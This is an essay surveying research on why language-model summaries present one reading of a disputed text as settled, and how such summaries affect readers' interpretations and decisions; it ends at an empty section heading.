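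Huang and colleagues based their figures on a similar assumption. They expected a third of the content to be centrist because a third of the articles came from centrist publishers. That holds only if the classifier would label a third of all the articles, or of their sentences, as centrist. A centrist publisher can print a partisan quotation, and a classifier that rarely uses the "center" label would find little centrist content in any summary.

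Instructions changed the results in both studies, though not always for the better. Gemini correctly identified 89% of the summaries that GPT-5 was asked to make left-wing and 61% of those it was asked to make right-wing. So a moderate tone is partly a default rather than a limit on what the model can write. When Huang and colleagues used several prompts that asked for fairness, the summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. If the missing names belong to the people who hold the opposing views, readers of these summaries are less likely to learn who disagrees.

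A "center" label can hide the same loss, because a summary could get that label by reporting which groups support the labor bill, which oppose it and why, or by reporting only that the bill "has sparked debate".

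## Why would a model favor the familiar reading?

The familiar reading of a text is the one people repeat most often in essays, study guides and online discussions. Foster and colleagues found models offering familiar interpretations that didn't fit the text they were given, but their benchmark can't show why this happens.

Training that rewards confident answers might explain why a model states a disputed reading as fact, and memory might explain why it chooses the familiar one, but neither alone would be a full explanation. Nobody seems to have traced a one-sided summary of a disputed book to its cause, so the evidence for each possible cause comes from experiments on related behavior.

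### Memory of famous books

Some models can recite famous books almost word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%, which is very high for an exact run of 50 tokens. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

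Models are more likely to memorize popular books. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues trained a version of the same Llama model to recite text and tested it on 32 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The more ratings a book had on Goodreads, the more of its wording the model tended to reproduce (a correlation of 0.5). *The Communist Manifesto* scored highest, with a median similarity of 0.95 out of 1. However, a related model also reproduced much of *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, which had only 344 ratings. Other researchers also found that models generally recall popular books better. In *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023), word-for-word recall rose with a book's number of editions and reviews. In *OWL* (2025), recall was high for *Of Mice and Men* and close to zero for less prominent works.

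To favor the familiar reading, a model would have to remember what people say about a book. Remembering the book's own words wouldn't be enough, because rival critics quote the same words. Models probably do remember the commentary, since popular books attract more essays and study guides, but these researchers tested recall of the books themselves.

A model that repeats what people usually say about a book won't always take a side. Many later critics have called *The Turn of the Screw* ambiguous, so a model that repeats their view might leave the book's central question open. The same model would present the advice in *The Prince* as sincere, because that is the most familiar reading. If models favor familiar readings mainly because they repeat their training data, they should summarize the dispute over James's book more fairly than the one over Machiavelli's.

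Memory of a particular book can't be the whole explanation, because Subbiah and colleagues found that models also made unpublished stories more conventional than their authors intended. Memories of other books may contribute. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 by hiding a character's name in a passage and asking the models to guess it. Their wrong guesses were more likely to be names associated with books they had memorized than with books they hadn't. If names can carry over from one story to another, interpretations might too, but the experiment tested only names.

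### Reading the book or remembering it

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* compares summaries from memory with summaries from the full text for 25 classics, including *Hamlet*, *Frankenstein* and *Ulysses*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of every book from its title and author alone, and five more from the full text. A model then compared each summary from memory with each summary from the text, which made 25 pairs per book. A pair scored 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the summary from the text was, and 0 if they were equal, so each book's total could range from −25 to 25.

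The full text usually won. The average was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. The main exceptions were *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. For the last two, Gemini's summaries scored between 19 and 25, but GPT-4.1's scored between −25 and −3. The researchers checked the summaries and found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, so its high score for that book may come from summarizing the text badly rather than remembering the poem well.

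These results are only indirect evidence about interpretation, because the prompts asked for the plot and ruled out literary analysis, and the judges scored completeness. A summary in which James's ghosts are real could be just as complete as one that leaves open whether they are.

The experiment also can't show how much a model relies on memory when it is given the text. The full-text prompt left out the title and told the model not to use prior knowledge, but a model trained on *Hamlet* will recognize it within a few lines. A better test would disguise a disputed book by changing its names, setting and wording while keeping the evidence for each reading. If summaries of the disguised version presented the same reading as settled just as often, memory of the book would be an unlikely cause.

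### Attention to endings

A model might also favor one reading because it neglects the parts of a book that support another. Kim and colleagues had noticed that some models gave too much space to endings, and Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, measured how models spread their summaries across 150 novels. Their method had four steps:

1. They split each novel into chapters and collected its plot summary from Wikipedia as the human comparison.
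2. Nine models summarized every novel with four prompts, which included either the full text or only the title and author, and either included or left out Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries.
3. Another model read each summary alongside one chapter at a time and listed the sentences that described that chapter. On four novels that two experts had also matched by hand, it scored 80 out of 100 on F1.
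4. The researchers gave each chapter a position from 0 (the start of the novel) to 1 (the end) and averaged the positions of the chapters that each summary described.

| Author of the summaries | Average position | Chapters that no sentence described |
|---|---|---|
| People (Wikipedia) | 0.54 | 22% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.57 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.54 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 35% |

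The tilt toward endings is modest. The novels had 32 chapters on average, so a difference of 0.03 moves the center of a summary by about one chapter. The average obscures a noticeable spike in GPT 5.4's coverage of the very end of the novels. Omitted chapters could matter more for some models. Qwen 3.5 9B's summaries skipped nearly half of the chapters, although this figure includes summaries written from the title alone, which skipped more.

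Memory doesn't seem to cause the tilt. Across the nine models, the average position was 0.57 when the prompt contained only the full text and 0.53 when it contained only the title and author. The models weren't reciting Wikipedia either. On BLEU, which measures shared wording from 0 to 100, their summaries scored between 1.9 and 6.8 against the Wikipedia summary of the same novel, while Wikipedia summaries of different novels scored 1.2 against each other. These scores might not detect a familiar reading that a model repeated in different words.

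Hicke and colleagues did not test whether overemphasizing endings leads a model to settle disputes. It plausibly could, because a novel's last chapters often seem to answer its main question, and a summary that focuses on them may present that answer as the meaning of the whole book. But in *The Turn of the Screw*, neglecting the early chapters would leave out evidence for both readings. Mrs. Grose's identification of Quint comes early, and so does the slip of the tongue that Edmund Wilson used to explain it away. The later chapters also contain evidence for both readings, including Flora's denial at the lake and Mrs. Grose's "I believe."

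The researchers also examined the attention weights of Qwen 3.5 9B, which measure how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes. They checked whether the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence being written described. For *Carmilla*, a vampire story with 17 chapters, it was in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, with 51 chapters, the figure was 25% to 33%. Four novels and one small model are not much evidence, but they suggest that a model can have trouble finding the relevant chapter in a long book. It might then rely on what is typical of such books, though nobody has shown this.

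Comparing Llama 4 Scout with GPT 5.4 is a simple way to test the theory about endings, because Llama 4 Scout's summaries don't favor them. If Llama 4 Scout presents disputed readings as settled as often as GPT 5.4 does, favoring endings probably isn't the reason.

### What merging could remove

Software that summarizes a book in chunks can also lose evidence when it merges the results. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which concerns merging retrieved passages to answer questions, argues that every merge risks losing information. In a long sequence of merges, the text that enters first goes through the most rewriting.

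An invented example shows how this could favor one reading. Suppose a program divides *The Turn of the Screw* into 28 chunks and merges their summaries in pairs, which takes five rounds (28 → 14 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1). If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each round, one that appears in a single chunk reaches the final summary with a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If ten chunks each contain the same point and each copy survives or disappears independently, the probability that at least one copy gets through is

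1 − (1 − 0.33)¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

The governess talks about the ghosts in chapter after chapter, but Mrs. Grose makes her slip only once, so merging would tend to preserve the governess's account. Here, merging favors whatever the text repeats most often, which may or may not be the most familiar reading outside the text.

There is little direct evidence that merging summaries removes evidence for less common readings. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from many documents, credits Ou and Lapata with showing that merging can amplify hallucinations. Their remedy, described in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), brings back source passages at each level, either beside the intermediate summaries or in place of them. But hallucinations are things a model adds, so an increase in them doesn't show that merging removes evidence. In Subbiah and colleagues'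 study of unpublished stories, the model that read the longer ones in chunks made the most unsupported interpretations, but it was also the weakest.

Having one model summarize the same book in a single prompt and in chunks would test whether merging the chunk summaries favors the familiar reading. Merging can't be the cause when the whole book fits in the prompt, as James's novella easily does in current models.

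### Training that rewards plain answers

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They first train a *base model* to continue text from a very large body of writing, then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If people prefer answers without hedges, or the reward model scores those answers higher, the chatbot will learn to avoid hedges.

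Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence that preference training discourages hedging in early GPT and Llama models. When they asked for some expression of confidence, base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and preference-trained models did the reverse. They also gave an open reward model answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements earned an average reward of 4.03, emphatically certain answers 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86.

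People's own preferences were much weaker. In the datasets behind that reward model, one of which consists of judgments about summaries, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. People slightly preferred plain statements to both hedges and emphatic certainty. A summary usually settles on a reading with a plain statement, such as "The ghosts prey on the children."

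Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

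Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. Afterward, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they got right, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. This suggests that the original bias was against hedged wording in general, separate from the models' ability to tell which answers were correct.

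These findings may not carry over to disputed books, because the questions studied had right answers and the hedges expressed doubt about them. "Critics disagree about whether the ghosts are real" is a plain statement, and a reward model might not penalize it. Researchers could check by giving reward models pairs of equally long summaries, one that takes one side of a dispute and one that reports the dispute. If the rewards were about equal, preference training would be a much less likely cause. They could also compare a base model's summaries with those of its preference-trained version.

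When a model hedges, its wording is a poor guide to its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question again several times and calculating the share of new answers that didn't contradict it. The confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" varied between kinds of task, and most phrases reflected similar levels of confidence. Even a model that hedged perfectly by this measure could mishandle a disputed book, because if it gave the ghost reading every time, it would count as fully confident however much critics disagreed.

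### A preference for the typical

*Typicality bias* might explain why a model would choose a familiar reading over an unfamiliar one. A dislike of hedges can't explain that choice when the model could state either reading just as plainly. According to research described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who compare answers tend to favor those to which a base model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training a chatbot on their choices would then push it toward conventional answers, and perhaps toward conventional readings.

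Some evidence suggests that preference training narrows what models write. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and preference training reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers to a question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This result is less worrying because a question about a misconception often has one right answer.

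*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, however, found that some models gave answers that were too varied, and that fine-tuning could correct either too much variety or too little. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), training after the base stage made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed how much it favored predictable writing when judging other texts. Particular training examples can also matter. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A few thousand study guides that all gave the same reading of *The Prince* might have a similar effect.

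### Do models agree with one another?

If models from rival companies favor the same readings, the explanation must be something they share. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for the view that models converge. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, and the metaphors seemed to fall into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

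Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the similarity threshold of 0.8. But the pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied passed it two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't fully explain the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test on the topic of time with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how much models usually agree.

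Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) included them and found that creative answers varied much less across models than across people.

An experiment on choosing important sentences comes closer to summarization. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance and kept the top 20%. If each person or model chooses b sentences, their measure is

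excess agreement = (sentences in common − sentences expected in common by chance) / b.

The chance figure comes from replacing the chosen sentences with others of similar length and position. In the median document, each reader or model chose 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers shared about 4.1 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Excess agreement was 0.04 for two readers and 0.20 for the two models. The median for all pairs of models was lower, at 0.093, and the smallest models agreed with each other no more than people did.

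The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they all received the same instruction and the readers received none. The researchers also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected from the models' choices at random too, the gap between the two frontier models and the readers fell by half.

The best models agreed with readers about as well as readers agreed with each other, so their choices weren't unusual. But if many models make the same reasonable choice about a disputed text, they may all leave out the same evidence. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models are consistent about what belongs in a summary, but that their judgments match people's only weakly to moderately. Models' ratings of what is important also matched what their summaries kept only weakly to moderately,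 so asking a model what it considers important isn't a reliable way to predict what its summary will include.

Models can also make common choices more often than people do, and rare ones less often. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), corrections made up 25% of teachers' comments on essays but 56% of models' comments, while questions to the student were uncommon among teachers and even rarer among models. If the same pattern held for readings of books, a reading favored by a modest majority of critics could appear in nearly all the summaries.

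Models don't always agree on a reading, however. The four models that Najera and colleagues tested often chose different themes for the same public comment, and DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave opposite readings of "Drop the lore man." When models agree, they aren't necessarily right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. If five models all read Machiavelli as sincere, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than five independent readings would be.

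An unpublished novel with an unresolved ending would help separate the possible causes. Researchers could first confirm that careful readers disagree about the ending, then give the whole text to models from several companies. No model could have memorized criticism of the book, and no software would have to merge chunks. If most of the models still resolved the ending the same way, the most likely causes would be habits they had all learned in training or a tendency to overlook the same evidence.

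## What does a one-sided summary do to the people who rely on it?

A student who reads a summary that treats the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* as real may come to no harm. She may well start to doubt the governess on her own if she reads the novella, though if she doesn't, she will probably keep believing that the ghosts are simply part of the plot. A one-sided summary matters more when a judge or an official relies on it, because their decisions affect other people.

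Nobody seems to have tested how a one-sided summary of a long, disputed text affects its readers. The closest evidence is a conceptual account of what people could lose, along with experiments on poems, product reviews and company reports.

### Why a model's answer might matter more than a person's

Teachers, critics and study guides settle disputed readings all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, writing about what they call ambiguity collapse, give three reasons to worry more when models do it. Models are cheap and always available, so people ask the same system about many different things, and any tendency to choose one meaning spreads across those uses. People may also accept a model's polished answer as final when they would argue with another person's interpretation. Finally, when a court or a medical body decides what a term means, identifiable people give reasons through a known procedure,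 and others can appeal or object. A model's answer usually comes with no such procedure.

The argument about scale also applies to popular study guides, which can give thousands of students the same reading. Whether people treat a model's answer as more final than a teacher's is an empirical question. Users can at least ask a model what else a passage might mean, which they can't do with a printed guide, but they have little reason to ask if they don't suspect that the meaning is disputed.

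### What people could lose

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the possible harms into three levels: the reader's own deliberation, the content of the answer, and shared language over time.

| Level | Harm | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Deliberative closure | People stop comparing interpretations for themselves |
| | Pedagogical erosion | People lose, or never develop, the skills that ambiguity exercises |
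| | Displacement of interpretive authority | The power to settle meanings passes from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy models |
| Content | Epistemic narrowing | Reasonable alternatives and borderline cases disappear from view |
| | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgment replaces the user's and looks like a neutral fact |
| Shared language | Interpretive lock-in | An early interpretation becomes the default as people reuse it |
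| | Monoculture | Different models all resolve an ambiguity in the same way |
| | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses without noticing, or an alliance that depended on an open term breaks up |
| | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to live with open questions |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their example of pedagogical erosion from F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*. Gatsby gazes across the water at a green light on the dock of Daisy, the woman he loves, and readers have long discussed what the light stands for. When someone asked a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot about it, it replied that the light "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". They object that this answer treats the meaning of an open symbol as settled, so students lose the chance to work it out.

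The objection is reasonable, but the word "my" suggests that the chatbot was playing Gatsby. An answer in his voice can explain what the light means to him but leaves open what it means in the novel, and a student might not notice the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite research in which students who used models often made less effort and reasoned less well, which is better evidence than a single exchange.

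Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It answered that the trampoline could count as landscaping, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Much of the criticism of this practice concerns whether models are reliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether the word has a single ordinary meaning, since landscaping can mean making land attractive, maintaining plants or altering the environment more generally. A judge would normally compare these definitions and defend a choice in public, so that a higher court could reject it.

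A judge, however, has to decide the case and can't leave the question open as a summarizer can. A judge who publishes a model's answer also gives the losing side a chance to challenge it. The risk seems greater when a summary influences a ruling and nobody mentions it.

In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand. The Bible, for example, has passages that might or might not qualify. A yes-or-no answer hides that uncertainty, whereas a short explanation of why the book is borderline would have let the staff decide.

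The harms to shared language are more speculative. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase into an unambiguous one and later editions copy it, readers may never learn that the original was ambiguous. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that giving an ambiguous term a single meaning can break up an agreement that depended on the ambiguity. That seems less likely for UN Security Council Resolution 242, because the governments that voted for it already knew they disagreed about how far Israel should withdraw. A summary that removed the ambiguity would be more likely to mislead journalists and voters.

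Some of these harms seem to be opposites. Monoculture results if all models choose the same meaning, but people may misunderstand one another if models choose different meanings for different users. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which several models applied principles that Anthropic had written to guide its own models. In 85% of scenarios, the models' answers differed on what counts as a benefit to humanity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think reasonable people would disagree too, and that agreement among the models might be more troubling because it would create a false consensus.

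Both concerns can be valid, since a person who uses only one model sees one answer whether or not other models agree with it. But if agreement and disagreement both count as signs of harm, comparing models' answers can't show whether the theory is right. Researchers would have to measure what happens to the people who use the models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not do this, but they call their work "conceptual and diagnostic" and hope that others will measure the harms.

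### One interpretation of a poem, or three

*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each participant read Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". For each poem, they had to find a distinctive word or phrase, a line that reveals the poet's voice and an element of style, then explain in two or three sentences what each contributes.

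The researchers randomly assigned 141 people to work alone, 115 to see one GPT-4o interpretation, and 144 to have access to three. Two graders with English degrees scored the answers. Participants rated how much each poem resonated with them, how much they enjoyed it and how confident they felt about interpreting it.

The table compares both groups with the people who worked alone and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the ratings, it gives the odds ratio for a higher rating, so 1 means no difference.

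| Measure | One AI interpretation | Three AI interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Features correctly identified | +4.8 points (0.2 to 9.4) | +5.1 points (0.8 to 9.5) |
| Quality of interpretation (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.87 (0.66 to 1.07) | +0.59 (0.40 to 0.78) |
| Quality of writing (scale of 1 to 5) | +1.04 (0.82 to 1.25) | +0.78 (0.58 to 0.99) |
| Resonance | 2.46 times (1.69 to 3.59) | 0.93 times (0.66 to 1.32) |
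| Enjoyment | 2.64 times (1.70 to 4.08) | 0.78 times (0.52 to 1.16) |
| Confidence | 2.46 times (1.43 to 4.23) | 0.70 times (0.42 to 1.16) |

Giving people one interpretation improved both their performance and their pleasure, while giving them three improved only their performance. The gain in pleasure came from people who had never taken a college humanities course. Among those who had, one interpretation made no significant difference to pleasure, and three reduced their confidence.

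The large gains in performance don't necessarily mean that people understood the poems better. GPT-4o had followed the same instructions as the participants, so those with AI help saw finished answers to their own task. About 15% of their answers were identical to GPT-4o's. Going by the published averages, these copies account for about a third of the gain in interpretation quality from seeing one AI interpretation and two-fifths of the gain from seeing three. People who copied also reported the least enjoyment and confidence.

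About half of the people given AI help said they hadn't used it, but their interpretations scored higher on average than those of people who worked alone (2.19 against 1.65 in the group with one interpretation). They may have absorbed something from GPT-4o's answer without realizing it. If so, people might also absorb a one-sided summary they think they are ignoring. But the people who chose not to use the help may also have been better or more motivated readers.

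Some participants who were given three interpretations felt they had nothing left to add. One wrote, "I just couldn't compete." This resembles the deliberative closure that occurs when a single interpretation hides the alternatives, but here it came from having too many interpretations. Giving readers more interpretations may therefore not always serve them better.

However, each of the three interpretations picked out different features of the poem, so participants didn't see a disagreement about what it meant. Being given three model answers to an exercise also differs from learning in one sentence that critics disagree about James's ghosts. At most, the result is a reason for a summary not to overwhelm readers with interpretations.

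The layout of the page may also have mattered, because it showed one interpretation and people had to click to see the others. In 42% of cases, they read only the visible one.

### Summaries that sell headphones

The purchase experiment in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) is more direct evidence that a distorted summary can change a decision. The researchers had models summarize product reviews and news interviews, and another model labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in 26.4% of cases on average, which the researchers counted as a change of framing. The models were mostly small, and all are now old.

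Seventy people then read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The published claim that people were "32% more likely" to buy refers to the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60%.

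These figures don't describe the effect of a typical summary. The experiment included only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and the researchers deliberately chose extreme changes, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only about 4% of the summaries of product reviews made this kind of change. Three of the models turned a positive review into a neutral one in 6% to 7% of their summaries, and the fourth did so in 21%. The most common change might therefore make people less likely to buy.

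The comparison also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the framing. People read either a full review or a distorted summary, and nobody read an accurate summary, so some of the gap could come from reading something shorter and tidier.

A peer reviewer objected that some changes in tone may be reasonable editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should keep the reviewer's own opinion, which seems right. But one of their examples supports the objection. A customer praises a tablet's apps and low price but complains about its storage and says she is returning it. The labeling model classified her review as neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary as negative. Since she was returning the tablet, the summary arguably conveyed her verdict well.

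Alessa and colleagues also acknowledged that they hadn't compared the models with human summarizers, who make mistakes too. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that figure came from questions about news events.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, in which AI summaries of hotel reviews increased purchase rates. Users also spent a smaller share of their effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. The increase in purchases doesn't show that the summaries were one-sided, because people may buy more just because choosing is easier. But people who read fewer of the original reviews are less likely to notice what a summary has left out.

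### Company reports without the caveats

A summary can also change a decision even when every fact in it is correct. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 300 sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4 mini cut them to 4–5% of their original length. At that rate, a summary of James's novella would be nearly 2,000 words long, and many everyday summaries cut far more than that.

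Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each original and each summary and judged the company's prospects as good, neutral or bad. The main measure was

flip rate = documents whose most likely judgment changed / all documents.

A model's judgment can change even when it gets the same text twice, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often this happens. The judgment changed for 7.0% of the reports and 5.7% of the calls when the model got the same text again, and for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls when it got the summary instead.

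Lost context seems to explain part of the difference. The researchers split each document into individual facts and labeled some as headlines and others as context, such as caveats and comparisons. For example, "sales rose 10%" would be a headline, and "mainly because the quarter had an extra week" would be context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries.

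When the researchers added the missing context to report summaries that had changed a judgment, the original judgment returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16% to 19%. For calls, the difference was smaller (33% compared with 19% to 27%). Asking the summarizer to keep caveats and comparisons also reduced how often summaries changed a judgment, from 31.5% to 21.2% for reports and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls.

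Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that some made companies look better and others made them look worse. Two investors who used different models could form different views of the same report. This outcome is closer to a breakdown of shared meaning than to monoculture.

The study used models rather than people as decision-makers, so its results are more directly relevant to software in which one model summarizes documents for another. A human analyst who knew the company might supply the missing context from memory. The researchers also didn't check which judgments proved correct, so the changed judgments weren't necessarily worse.

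### How well the experiments test the theory

The experiments most strongly support the concern about content. People and models made different choices after reading altered or incomplete summaries. But a summary of a product review can be checked against the reviewer's opinion, while a disputed text may have no agreed verdict to check against. Most readers of a one-sided summary of a novel won't base a decision on it, and will only be misled about what critics agree on. The effects on decisions matter more for policy documents, where a summary's framing could influence a vote or a rule.

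The evidence on deliberation is mixed. The poem experiment shows that a single interpretation can help inexperienced readers enjoy a poem and write about it. But Zhi and colleagues didn't ask participants to interpret another poem without help, so the study can't show whether they had learned anything or come to depend on the model.

Scores and ratings might also fail to detect the harm that concerns Gur-Arieh and colleagues most. A reader who learns only one interpretation, enjoys the poem and writes a good answer counts as a success in the experiment. In their view, she may have lost something without realizing it, because she had no indication of alternatives. To detect that loss, researchers would have to ask her what other interpretations she thinks are possible.

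None of these experiments measures long-term effects, so the claims about shared language remain untested. A summary could become the standard account of a text only through years of reuse. Study guides and encyclopedias may already have supplied the standard account of some books, and it would be difficult to separate a model's influence from theirs.

Researchers could test the effects on individual readers more easily. They could give people who don't know *The Turn of the Screw* one of three summaries: one that says the ghosts are real, one that says the governess imagines them, or one that says critics disagree. Half of each group would then read the novella. A month later, everyone would say what happens in it, how sure they are, and whether a careful reader could disagree. If those who read the novella gave similar answers whichever summary they had seen, one-sided summaries would mainly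 be a danger to people who read only the summary.

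## When should a summary mention a dispute, and in what words?

Telling readers that critics disagree about a text takes up space, and it can make a trivial quarrel look important. A summary should mention a dispute when four conditions hold:

1. Competent readers defend each of the rival readings from the text.
2. The summary would say something different depending on which reading was right.
3. The difference matters for what the reader wants to do.
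4. There is room to mention the dispute without crowding out something more important.

A writer can leave out the dispute if there is no room for it or the reader has no use for it, but still shouldn't state one side as fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that an image generator asked for a woman in a kitchen has to give her an age and a build, because a picture can't leave them blank. In prose, a writer can leave the disputed point open. "A governess believes that ghosts are threatening the children in her care" does this in only 12 words, without taking a position on whether the ghosts exist.

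A summary needs to mention an objection to its account of a story only if competent readers have made a serious case for that objection, as they have for doubting the governess in *The Turn of the Screw*. Almost any statement about a story is open to some objection. A handout for literature students from Idaho State University separates plot from interpretation by asking whether anyone can disagree. By this test, the three spirits' visits to Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* count as plot because no reader can deny them. The test is useful for students, but a determined reader could argue that Scrooge dreamed the spirits, since he wakes in his own bed.

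Many scholarly disputes fail the condition that a dispute must affect what the summary says. For example, if critics disagreed about which real house James had in mind for his setting, no plot summary would change.

Whether a summary should mention a dispute also depends on why someone is reading it. A parent deciding whether a ten-year-old should read the novella needs to know that it is frightening and that a boy dies, but the argument over the ghosts probably won't affect the decision. For a student about to write an essay on the governess, that argument is one of the most important things to know.

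Users often type only "summarize this", without saying what the summary is for. Razeghi recommends asking a specific question when the right answer depends on something the user hasn't said. That would suit a lawyer who forgot to name a jurisdiction, but most people who ask for a summary don't want a question back. A short clause about the dispute is a better default. It adds only about ten words for a reader who doesn't need it, whereas omitting it can give a reader a false belief that they have no reason to check.

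### A fringe theory, a settled dispute and a single line

Eric Solomon published a theory that Mrs. Grose is the villain of James's novella, and he argued for it from the text. The theory arguably meets every condition except the one about room. A 60-word summary should leave it out, because explaining it would mean dropping something that far more readers care about. A long survey of the criticism could include it in a sentence that names Solomon.

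The dispute over whether Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* (1702) was sincere ended long ago. Dissenters were Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. The anonymous pamphlet proposed banishing people who attended their services and hanging their preachers, and some readers took the proposal seriously. The author turned out to be Defoe, a Dissenter himself, who was mocking the extremists whose style he had copied. Scholars still discuss how the irony works, but they don't think he wanted the hangings.

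A summary of Defoe's *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters* should call the pamphlet a parody. Saying "Readers disagree about whether Defoe was serious" would create false doubt. If the summary is about the pamphlet's reception, it should add that some people were fooled. Keeping close to the text can also mislead, since "Defoe proposes hanging dissenting preachers" matches the pamphlet's wording but gets its meaning backward.

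A one-line summary usually has no room for critics, so it has to be neutral. For James, attributing the account to the governess achieves this. Attribution doesn't work for Machiavelli's *The Prince*, because readers dispute whether he meant what he wrote. A summary could instead call it "a short book in the form of advice to a prince on winning and keeping power", since even readers who take the book as satire agree that it has that form.

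### Rules that editors and developers already use

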